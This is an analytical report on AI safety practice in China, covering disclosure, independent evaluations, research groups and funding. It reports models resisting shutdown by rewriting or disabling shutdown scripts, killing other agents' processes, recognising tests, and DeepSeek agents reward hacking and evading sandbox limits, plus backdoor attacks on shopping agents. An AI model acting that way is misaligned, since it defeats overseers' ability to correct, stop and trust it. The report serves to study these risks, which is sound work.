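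DeepSeek disclosed embarrassing technical details at a time when it published almost nothing on frontier risks. While American critics were accusing it of copying, it said that some web pages in its training data contained large numbers of answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' transparency, still found the account incomplete because DeepSeek did not separate pages it had collected itself from existing public datasets.

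The law explains some of the difference between countries. California now requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have similar laws. In China, companies submit their compulsory test results to officials, and the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risk. Chinese companies that publish frontier risk tests therefore do so voluntarily, even though the results may embarrass them.

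Shanghai has drafted a standard that would partly change this. It lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous abilities a model might have, but its provisions on what companies should evaluate cover only cyberattacks. It would require a detailed report on methods and errors, but as a recommended standard it would not be binding on its own.

Law can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards years before California required anything. Their customers and employees expected it, and their rivals did it too. Mistral operates under the European Union's AI rules and still publishes very little about safety.

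Chinese companies may be finding their own reasons to publish. MiniMax chose to announce M4's attacks on cryptography and on the company's own systems. A few years ago a Chinese company would probably have thought it reckless to disclose this. Ma presented it in a state-run newspaper as an example of responsible behaviour, so officials evidently don't mind such admissions as long as the company also says what it has done about them. The announcement was also good advertising for a company with a product to launch, since a model that can break new cryptography must be very capable.

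That is a reason to expect companies to disclose more about dangers that make their models look impressive, such as hacking, than about unflattering ones. A company gains little by announcing that its model cheats on tests or tampers with the script meant to shut it down. DeepSeek's new policy covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks, so the statement with its next model should show whether the company will publish bad news about both.

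## What outside tests show about Chinese models

A company that publishes no safety results may still have built a safe model, and outside testers can check whether it has. Since 2025 they have tested enough Chinese models to show that these models' safeguards are on average weaker than those of American models. But safeguards differ more between companies within each country than between the two countries, and how much a company discloses is only a rough guide to how its models behave.

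### How the Frontier AI Risk Monitor works

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, a public website that tracks models from leading developers around the world. It began with 15 developers and four risk areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. By mid-2026 it covered 47 models and had added manipulation as a risk area, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about host Nathan Labenz's two weeks in China that July.

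Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score in every area. The capability score rises with the model's ability to do dangerous work, such as exploiting a software flaw or troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. The safety score rises when the model refuses harmful requests and withstands attempts to get around its refusals. Concordia AI combines the two scores into a risk index, which goes up as a model becomes more capable and down as it becomes safer. For loss of control, it treats dishonesty as an early warning, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

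*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of its first report, gives the best scores any model had reached on three cyberattack tests. The averages in the last row are calculated from these scores.

| Test | What it measures | Best score in 2024 | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software flaws | 55.4 | 91.7 |
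| CyBench | Hacking exercises | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Average | | 49.8 | 73.2 |

Suppose one model held all three records and had a safety score of 80 out of 100 in both years. A simple risk index would multiply its capability by the share of the safety score it lacks, which is 20 percent. Concordia AI's own formula may weight things differently. The index would rise 47 percent, from 10.0 in 2024 to 14.6 in 2025, even though the model's safeguards were no worse. To keep the index at 10.0 as capability rose, the developer would have had to raise the safety score to about 86.

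Models with the same index can differ in important ways. On the simple formula, a weak model with a capability score of 30 and a safety score of 50 gets an index of 15, and so does a strong model with a capability score of 75 and a safety score of 80. If both have open weights and someone trains away their refusals, the first model's index rises to 30 and the second's to 75. The index also isn't a probability, so having twice the index doesn't mean a model is twice as likely to cause a disaster, and it doesn't account for how many people use each model.

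### The Monitor's results, from 2025 to July 2026

In its first report, published in November 2025, Concordia AI found record risk indices in all four areas. Over a year, the highest index rose by 17 percent for chemical risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures reflect only the riskiest model in each area, so a single careless release can raise them. A record index also doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is intolerable. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) a few months earlier, it found none over its red lines.

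The index for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry spiked early and then fell for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, while the biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low throughout, but another American model, xAI's Grok, had the sharpest rise in the index for loss of control. The models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax were presumably getting more capable while their index fell. If so, the three companies must have improved their safeguards against misuse, although they published almost nothing about it.

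Most companies' safeguards were poor in 2025, wherever the companies were based. On a set of harmful biology requests, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the time, and 35 percent refused less than 20 percent of the time. On a test with 31 ways of getting around refusals, only GPT and Claude consistently scored above 80.

Concordia AI reported in May that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated. This may be because refusals are easier to fix. A developer can see that a model answered a question about pathogens, train it to refuse and test it again the next day. It is much harder to work out why an agent deceived its user during a long task, or to be sure that retraining has removed the tendency rather than taught the model to hide it.

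Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the Monitor on 19 July 2026. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17 to 50 percent of the year before, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is probably partly real, since models became much better at hacking in 2026. The new version may also have contributed, because harder or different tests can move an index even when the models stay the same. The announcement covered models from around the world, so it is weak evidence about Chinese models.

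### The DeepSeek shutdown tests

Concordia AI's November 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro is much more detailed than the Monitor. DeepSeek paid for it, but the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. The testers compared the model's August version with its April version, GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

The most alarming result in Concordia AI's public summary is that the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. The summary does not give the number of cases, so readers can't judge how much of the gap might be luck. With 25 cases in each condition, the model would have rewritten the script 10 times without guardrails and 3 times with them, a difference that could partly be luck. With 200 cases in each, the counts would be 80 and 24, and luck could not plausibly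 explain the difference. The phrase "relevant cases" also suggests that the testers left some runs out.

Which figure matters more depends on whether people use DeepSeek's own service or download the weights. Labenz observes that American specialists usually ask about the worst an open model could do in anyone's hands, whereas Chinese rules apply to the service a business builds on it. A Chinese regulator might therefore look mainly at the 12 percent. The 40 percent is at least as important for people in other countries, where nobody may be supervising the service.

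In other tests, the model's safety score fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers tried to get around its safeguards. The guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. Stan reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026) that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

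Still, the August version was much safer than the April one. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It was also worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, because its attempts were easier to spot.

Much of this reassurance comes from the model's limited capabilities. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the American government's AI testing centre at NIST, puts the April version about eight months behind the frontier in capability, a longer lag than most estimates for the best Chinese models. DeepSeek's next model will probably be better at hacking and biology, and its safeguards may not improve as fast.

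A second Beijing group, Fangcun AI, had found similar behaviour in a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in October. Blanco (2026) reports in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* that the model disabled its shutdown script in 39 percent of tests when the testers only warned it of a coming shutdown. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to between 2 and 3 percent.

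This large drop suggests that the model is not determined to survive at all costs. It seems to treat the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task, and usually complies once told that the shutdown takes priority. That is better than a model that resists regardless of instructions. But a business running hundreds of agents will sometimes forget the instruction, and 2 percent of a large number of shutdowns is still a lot of failures. In some runs the model also killed other agents' processes to get more memory for itself.

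AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash had stronger safety controls than earlier DeepSeek models but could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

The figures of 39 and 40 percent come from different models and tests, so their similarity may be a coincidence. They also don't show that DeepSeek's models resist shutdown more than American ones. Showing that would require running the same test on both.

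### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Neo Research, a small laboratory in Singapore, studied this in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu and published its findings in early June 2026. It used an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional scenario where someone threatens its goals or continued operation, then looked for signs that the model had recognised the scenario as invented. In DeepSeek V4 Pro's case, for example, its reasoning described the situation as probably fictional.

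Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to recognising it nearly as often as American models. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80 percent on this measure. Neo Research attributed the rise to a general leap in the Chinese models' abilities, so developers may not be able to prevent it without making their models less capable overall.

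Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 40 percent of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested and in 5 percent when it does. If it recognises the test 10 percent of the time, testers will record misbehaviour in 36.5 percent of runs. If the next version recognises the test 80 percent of the time but otherwise behaves the same, they will record only 12 percent, even though it will misbehave just as often in real use.

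Recognizing a test can also make a model more likely to sabotage the shutdown, because it may decide it is in a story and do what the story seems to call for. Concordia AI saw frequent signs that models recognized its shutdown tests and its test of whether agents turn against their operators, so the true rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro could be higher or lower than 40 percent.

The problem affects loss-of-control scores much more than misuse scores. If a model refuses to help with a nerve agent because it suspects a test, it will probably also refuse a real criminal, since the two requests look alike. A loss-of-control test set in a fictional company with an easily found shutdown script is easier to tell from real life. Concordia AI's finding that loss-of-control safety has stagnated may therefore be hard to interpret, and an improvement would be even harder to interpret.

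American models began to recognise when they were being tested before Chinese models did, which may have made them look better behaved than Chinese models of the same period. Now that Chinese models are catching up in this ability, part of that gap could disappear without anyone having made Chinese models safer. Testers mostly detect this recognition from what a model writes in its reasoning, so they can miss a model that notices the test without mentioning it.

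### Whether two companies account for the American lead

Labenz accepts that the leading American models have stronger safeguards than Chinese ones, but he argues that if you left out OpenAI and Anthropic, "a lot of the safety differential that gets reported would disappear". Anthropic sponsored the episode, and the argument makes the company look good, but the test results give it considerable support.

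In September 2025 the American standards agency, NIST (2025), reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4 among the American models tested. The evaluation therefore compared one Chinese company with the two strongest American ones, and it doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with Grok or Gemini.

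A Stanford test of how well models refuse harmful requests allows a wider comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives results for eight companies from late 2025, with a maximum score of 1:

| Company | Average score | System and operational risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Alibaba | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.74 | 0.64 |
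| Meta | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Zhipu | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The five American companies average 0.74 and the three Chinese ones average 0.61. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the American average falls to 0.62 and the lead shrinks from 0.13 to 0.01, so Labenz's claim holds almost entirely on this test.

But his result depends heavily on xAI. Without it, Google DeepMind and Meta average 0.73, which restores nearly the whole American lead. Removing the best companies from only one side is also somewhat unfair. If Alibaba is removed from the Chinese side, the remaining Chinese companies average 0.52, and the American lead returns to 0.10.

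The results also differ by type of harm. The three remaining American companies lead the Chinese by 0.50 to 0.39 on system and operational risks, a category that includes hacking and is close to frontier risk. The Chinese companies lead by 0.66 to 0.59 on societal risks, which are closer to what Chinese regulators test.

The sample is also flawed. It included a small version of Zhipu's model, and DeepSeek's R1 was several months older than the Claude and GPT models. Both companies would probably have done better with larger or newer models, which would have helped Labenz's case.

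Tests in which people try to break a model's safeguards fit his argument less well. In July 2026, FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four American models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. This supports the idea that Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of other American companies. But according to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, ranks Chinese models below Gemini and Grok, and Labenz says Gleave agrees with the Monitor on this order. Some of the American lead against deliberate attacks therefore remains even when OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded.

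Open weights may explain much of the remaining safety gap between Chinese and American models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reported that open-weight models did worst in tests by the American security company Gray Swan. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so comparing the two countries partly means comparing open models with closed ones. Concordia AI's first Monitor report counts against this explanation, because it found open and closed models about equally safe except in biology. But the Monitor's 2025 results mostly covered answers to questions, and the gap between open and closed models may be larger for agents or under determined attack. The best way to find out would be to run the same tests on open-weight models from both countries.

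Models from the same country can also differ a good deal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports separately on each of 78 models, measures the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break a model's safeguards. The chance was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, two of the newest American models. Someone choosing a model would learn more from its own results than from its maker's nationality or reputation.

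How much a company publishes about safety also doesn't reliably predict its test results. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a great deal and did best on the Stanford test, while DeepSeek published little and did badly. But Alibaba, which also published little, scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta, which published much more, and xAI came last a few months after publishing a safety framework. Whether a model refuses harmful requests is also one of the easiest things for outsiders to test. A lack of disclosure is most harmful for loss of control, where test results are hardest to trust and outsiders need to know what a company found in its own tests and what it did about it.

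## Who does alignment research in China and how they are connected

Most Chinese groups that publish research on problems such as deception and misuse are university labs. Companies publish less, and very few groups are independent of universities, companies and the state.

A research network is thin if few people work in it, or if it depends on so few employers and organisers that losing one would seriously damage it. A field that publishes hundreds of papers a year can still be thin in the second sense.

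### How many papers

Concordia AI has counted Chinese papers on frontier safety since 2023, and most figures about the size of the field come from it. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts a paper or preprint if Chinese authors contributed substantially and it deals with the safety of frontier models, mostly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. This includes research on misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The count leaves out research on smaller models, however relevant, along with work on autonomous weapons and on protecting data or model weights.

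The first two rows below come from that edition, and their dates are approximate. The third comes from Concordia AI's review of 2024. The last two come from the July 2026 edition, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

| Period | Papers a month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average |
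| November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | Average for the year |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

Output has almost certainly grown, but perhaps by less than the table suggests. Monthly counts are noisy, partly because researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines. If a typical month in early 2026 had 45 papers, April's figure would overstate the pace by about a quarter, but the pace would still be two and a half times that of 2024.

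The rule about large models probably exaggerates the growth too. A lab that switched from studying how to fool small image classifiers to studying how to fool large language models adds to the count without having taken up a new concern. Chinese research on large models also expanded overall in these years, so safety's share of it may not have risen. And it isn't established that the 2026 edition used the same rules as the 2024 one. The series is good evidence that the field grew, but not of how fast it grew.

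### How many groups

The number of groups is even harder to track over time. Concordia AI looks at the last two or three people listed on each paper, usually the senior researchers who guided the work. In the 2024 edition, it called a group "key" if at least one of these people had three qualifying papers.

Concordia AI listed 13 groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, although publication had more than doubled in between. The number fell because Concordia AI had raised its standard for inclusion. It dropped five groups that hadn't published enough, merged two into one and added four.

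By December 2024 the list had grown to 24. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety their main subject, but part of the increase may be due to the database's expansion. It now covered about 20 months instead of 13 and, judging by the monthly averages, held roughly twice as many papers. If the three papers needed to make the list could come from any part of that period, a professor who published at a steady rate was much more likely to qualify.

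The 2026 edition lists 28 groups, four more than before. That is a small increase for a field whose monthly output had roughly tripled since 2024, so either the established groups produced most of the additional work or Concordia AI tightened its criteria for inclusion again.

The rule is also misleading about who works on safety. A professor who supervises three safety papers and twenty on other subjects counts as running a key group, while a company team that works on safety full-time but publishes nothing isn't counted.

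### Universities and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes. At April's rate, that would be five or six papers a month.

*Profile*, an article from the German think tank MERICS, which studies China, describes the laboratory as one of China's "New R&D Institutes". Its director, Zhou Bowen, was chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com. The laboratory is state-backed, but Zhou's career gives it links to industry. It also has links to universities. Tsinghua's electronic engineering department lists on its website *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's 2025 test of recent models against its red lines. That study had 36 authors and covered seven kinds of risk.

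Peking University has at least two groups working on alignment. One, the Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers could decode beliefs from a language model's internal activity with a simple linear method, which suggests that the model can to some extent represent what people think. This matters for alignment because a model that tracks what its user believes can more easily deceive that user.

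Yang Yaodong, also at Peking University, has worked on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Researchers hope such methods will eventually let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, a problem often called superalignment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) included superalignment among its research topics.

One group at Tsinghua worked with the company RealAI to study whether altered images could mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Another group's method, also from Tsinghua, used a team of chatbots to attack a system of several AI agents. Both are examples of robustness research, the study of whether a model keeps behaving properly when someone tries to make it misbehave.

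A group at Tianjin University built OpenEval, a test used to check, among other things, whether a model seeks power and whether it would cooperate with other AI systems. So Chinese academics were testing for signs of loss of control by early 2024, more than two years before DeepSeek published a policy on it.

Concordia AI found that eight of the 11 groups in its 2024 edition had a senior safety researcher who had been nominated for a best-paper award at a top conference, ranked among the most-cited 2 percent of scientists in their field, or both. These honours cover whole careers, so they show that able people had taken up safety research, but not that their work on it was good.

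Interpretability was the weakest area in 2024, though its share grew during the year. The count understates interpretability work because it excludes research on models below a certain size, which interpretability researchers often use.

### What company researchers contribute

Concordia AI found only two private company labs among the key groups in May 2024, and five by the end of the year. The first two seem to have been ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft is an American company, and the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. So in May 2024 there may have been no key group at a Chinese company's lab in China.

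The ByteDance team worked on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put one of the team's papers on its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023.

Researchers at Tencent's WeChat AI worked with Peking University on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. A shopping agent with a backdoor might compare products fairly until a request contains a certain word, and then always choose the same seller. They had substantial success attacking agents that shop online or use software tools. Alibaba's 2023 collection of provocative questions for chatbots is an earlier example of alignment work at a platform company.

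DeepSeek's most informative alignment work appears in an engineering paper. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the system in which DeepSeek's agents practise. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it can read files and run commands, and the training software scores its work. One unit of the system provides about three million sandboxes a day, so people can inspect only a tiny fraction of what the agents do.

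Some agents tried to earn their scores without doing the task. They looked for leftover answers in system files, tried to forge requests from the user, and searched outside the sandbox for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write. After DeepSeek restricted access to some files and internal channels, one agent tried to get around the new limits. The attempt damaged the file system and forced it to shut down.

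DeepSeek now controls which files and communication channels an agent can use, and which outside services it can reach for each task. Agents also build many of the practice tasks, so DeepSeek gives those agents separate accounts and deletes the data they leave behind to keep the answers out of the finished tasks.

These controls block an agent's routes to an answer but don't directly make it less inclined to look for one. They may still help with alignment, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so an agent that can't gain from cheating is less likely to learn it. Huang and colleagues tested how fast and efficiently the system runs, but not how much the controls reduced reward hacking. They warn that the controls solve only part of the problem, and that checking the final output can't reliably show whether an agent did the task as intended.

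Companies tend to disclose mainly the dangers that make their models look impressive. This paper is an exception, since an agent that searches for leftover answers is embarrassing. But DeepSeek reported the behavior in a long paper about storage and scheduling, where few customers or regulators would look for it.

The paper also shows how little a count of papers can measure. Only a small part of it is about misbehaviour, so it may not count as safety research. If it does, it adds one to the monthly total, the same as a short list of test questions, even though it has more than a hundred authors. Concordia AI's rule would then count the last of them, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, as one of the people who guided the research.

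Three of its authors, including the first, are affiliated with Tsinghua. Joint papers like this one let a company contribute to safety research with few specialists of its own. WeChat AI has also written joint papers with Peking University, and ByteDance with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

### How many people work on alignment in companies

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, November 2026) gives the only figure for company staff, a rough estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. If that held for all nine companies SemiAnalysis reviewed, the total would be 45 to 90. Google DeepMind alone had 30 to 50 people in its alignment and frontier safety teams in 2024.

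CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community in China and know company employees through its courses, so they are in a good position to guess. But they don't explain how they got the number, and they were asking for donations and investment to help fill the gap. The estimate may also miss people whose main job is something else, such as the DeepSeek infrastructure engineers who worked on reward hacking.

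Their project would place auditors inside companies to find and repair faulty training tasks, many of which come from outside vendors. They report that two-thirds of the training environments published by Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, leaked information through the code's change history. An agent trained in such environments could learn to search for an answer instead of working one out. If outsiders can find this much in published environments, a few full-time auditors could probably do a lot of good inside a company.

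### Concordia AI as a connector

Much of the contact between these groups, and between them and foreigners, goes through Concordia AI. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the American research group FAR.AI, Ng describes it as a Beijing-based social enterprise. Besides testing models and counting papers, it runs seminars and fellowships and advises companies.

*Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. Speakers at Concordia AI's forum that July, held at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Zhou Bowen.

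Concordia AI helped write China's best-known red lines, tested DeepSeek's model for a fee, measures the field and explains it to foreigners. It does this openly, and its report on DeepSeek was unflattering. But the number of roles it fills shows how thin the network is. If Concordia AI lost its income or its permission to operate, foreigners would lose their main guide to Chinese safety research, and China would lose one of its few outside testers. Concordia AI also has some interest in showing that the field is growing, which is another reason to want a second count of the papers.

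### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI development and safety research network", whereas its English name puts safety before development. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the association describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025.

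The association helped diplomacy by giving foreign institutes a Chinese body to deal with. MERICS notes that China was absent when safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union first met as a network in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* argues that China couldn't formally join important technical discussions at least partly because it had no such institute.

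Some of the association's member institutions are under government ministries, and all are subject to state supervision, but DigiChina found no clear sign that the association itself was a government office.

In July 2025 the association hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned at the session about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sessions like this give safety researchers an audience. But the association has no staff or budget of its own, so it can't hire researchers. It connects existing groups without making the network much larger.

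### International dialogues and other meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists, bring together senior scientists. Concordia AI describes two agreements from 2024. In Beijing in March, participants proposed five red lines for AI systems: copying themselves without approval, seeking power, helping people develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. In Venice in September, they called for safety frameworks for frontier models, global funding for safety research and better coordination of safety oversight within countries.

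It is hard to say how much these statements changed. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published their own red lines on some of the same subjects 16 months after the Beijing meeting. However, Premier Li Qiang had already called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, so the scientists didn't introduce the idea to Chinese politics. The dialogues probably did more to show that prominent Chinese researchers shared these worries and to help them get to know their foreign colleagues.

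Researchers also meet at official and unofficial conferences. Participants in an April 2025 conference in Singapore included the head of safe AI at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a researcher from Tsinghua, OpenAI's head of safety systems and the chief executive of FAR.AI (SCAI, 2025).

The chief executives of four Chinese start-ups also discussed AI safety at a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference in June 2024. Baichuan's chief executive compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's mentioned the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. Both are founders of their companies, and they have spoken publicly about catastrophic danger much less often than their American rivals.

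Chinese and American companies can evidently work together on the technical details of safety when the task is narrow enough. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international standards group, published two documents on how to test language models and the applications built on them. Concordia AI reports that Ant Group employees wrote most of one, and that people from Baidu, Tencent, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI helped write or review the two documents. The standard for applications included five tests for "excessive agency", meant to prevent an AI system from causing unintended consequences.

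### Where the network is thinner than the Western one

At April's rate, Chinese institutions would produce nearly 700 frontier safety papers a year, so the subject is not neglected there. The Western total is probably larger, but nobody seems to have counted Western papers by Concordia AI's rules, so there is no proof. A fair comparison would also need a rule for counting papers with both Chinese and Western authors, such as several 2024 studies of how AI could help people misuse science. Comparisons of research groups have the same problem.

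China doesn't obviously lack meetings on AI safety. At the 2024 World AI Conference, 15 of the 107 forums (14 percent) were about AI safety and governance, up from 10 of 133 (8 percent) the year before. Regular dialogue with the West was much more limited. Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024, and only two of them focused on frontier safety. Several more have started since, so the count is probably out of date.

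There are no figures on how many Chinese papers have authors from more than one institution, how many join a company to a university, or how many would lose that link if Shanghai AI Laboratory were left out. Someone could probably work out most of this from Concordia AI's database, which already records who wrote each paper. Until then, the claim that Chinese researchers are less connected to each other than Western ones is only a plausible guess.

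China has plenty of official bodies working on AI safety, so "thin" would be misleading here too. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* highlights five Chinese institutions that between them perform functions of the American and British safety institutes. At least three government-backed research institutions had published frontier safety tests or benchmarks by the end of 2024. However, China's official bodies divide their attention among many subjects. CAICT's testing platform, for example, covers gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality".

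Full-time safety posts are probably scarcer in China than in the West. The rough estimate of five to ten people per company suggests this, but university papers can't be used to count the people who have made safety their career. EconoTimes notes that Concordia AI's figures measure published research rather than full-time jobs outside established institutions. No comparable survey of such jobs exists for either China or the West, so the size of the difference is unknown.

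The clearest difference between Chinese and Western research networks is in independent safety groups, as the *International AI Safety Report*'s list of writers suggests. Concordia AI is the only Chinese group on that list, and it also appears repeatedly in accounts of Chinese testing, conferences and foreign exchanges. Newer groups are starting up, but one of them, CMLKevin and Sun's, was still looking for funding in November 2026.

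## Why few independent safety groups have formed in China

China has hardly any AI safety organisations that are independent of AI developers, universities and government, while the United States and Britain have dozens. Proposed explanations are scarce money, restrictive law, a lack of jobs, and a culture in which the ideas behind the Western groups have little appeal. The evidence for the first three is much stronger than the evidence for the cultural explanation.

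### How the Western network grew

The Western groups grew out of online discussion and private donations. The oldest, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in Atlanta in 2000 and later moved to California. In 2009 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning where many future researchers first read about the dangers of AI. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do good, spread from Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area over the next few years. Its members look for serious problems that few people are working on, and many decided AI was one.

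Rich donors came to the same view, and some of their gifts were large:

- In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams.
- In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years.
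- In January 2019 Open Philanthropy provided $55 million over five years to start CSET, the Georgetown research centre.
- In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months.

If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including an office and computing power, $40 million pays for 200 researchers for a year. Funding on this scale let people start organisations that had nothing to sell.

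It also paid for the steps between reading about AI safety and working on it. Suppose a computer science student in Manchester reads an essay on LessWrong. She takes a free online course, then spends a summer on a fellowship that pays her to work with an experienced researcher. A small grant lets her finish the paper they started. By then several organisations know her work, and one hires her. She is never without an income for long, and she doesn't need a professor or an AI company to approve of her subject.

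The Western network has weaknesses too. It depends on a few donors, and it lost one of the biggest in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. Within months of its launch, the fund had promised more than $100 million to various causes, including AI safety. Moskovitz and another leading donor, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic, so some groups that are independent of AI developers are funded by people who own shares in one.

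### Chinese donors

Nick Corvino argues that independent safety work in China mainly lacks money. In an essay of 5 October 2026 for ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he wrote that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money". Few philanthropists support them, and few organisations can offer full-time posts.

EconoTimes compared his argument with national figures on giving from *Giving China 2024*, a survey by a philanthropy institute at Tsinghua University and the data company Yishan. The figures cover money and goods given in 2023 to Red Cross bodies and registered non-profits, which are officially called "social organisations".

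| Donations in 2023 | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 151.0 | 100% |
| From enterprises | 115.6 | 76.58% |
| From individuals | 33.9 | 22.42% |
| To scientific research | 14.6 | 9.65% |

None of these figures measures funding for AI safety. The research category could include anything from cancer drugs to astronomy. If 0.1% of it went to AI safety, the field received 14.6 million yuan (about $2 million), enough to pay 40 researchers $50,000 each for a year. At 0.001%, it received about $20,000, less than half of one such salary. The survey is consistent with either share. It also leaves out government research grants, what companies spend on their own staff, and payments to any safety group registered as a business.

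The survey does support Corvino's more general point that Chinese philanthropy is small. The total of 151 billion yuan, about $21 billion, was roughly 0.12 percent of China's economic output. *Giving USA*, an annual survey, estimates that Americans gave $557 billion that year, or about 2 percent of output. The American figure includes gifts to churches, and the two surveys count differently in other ways, but these differences can't explain a gap this wide.

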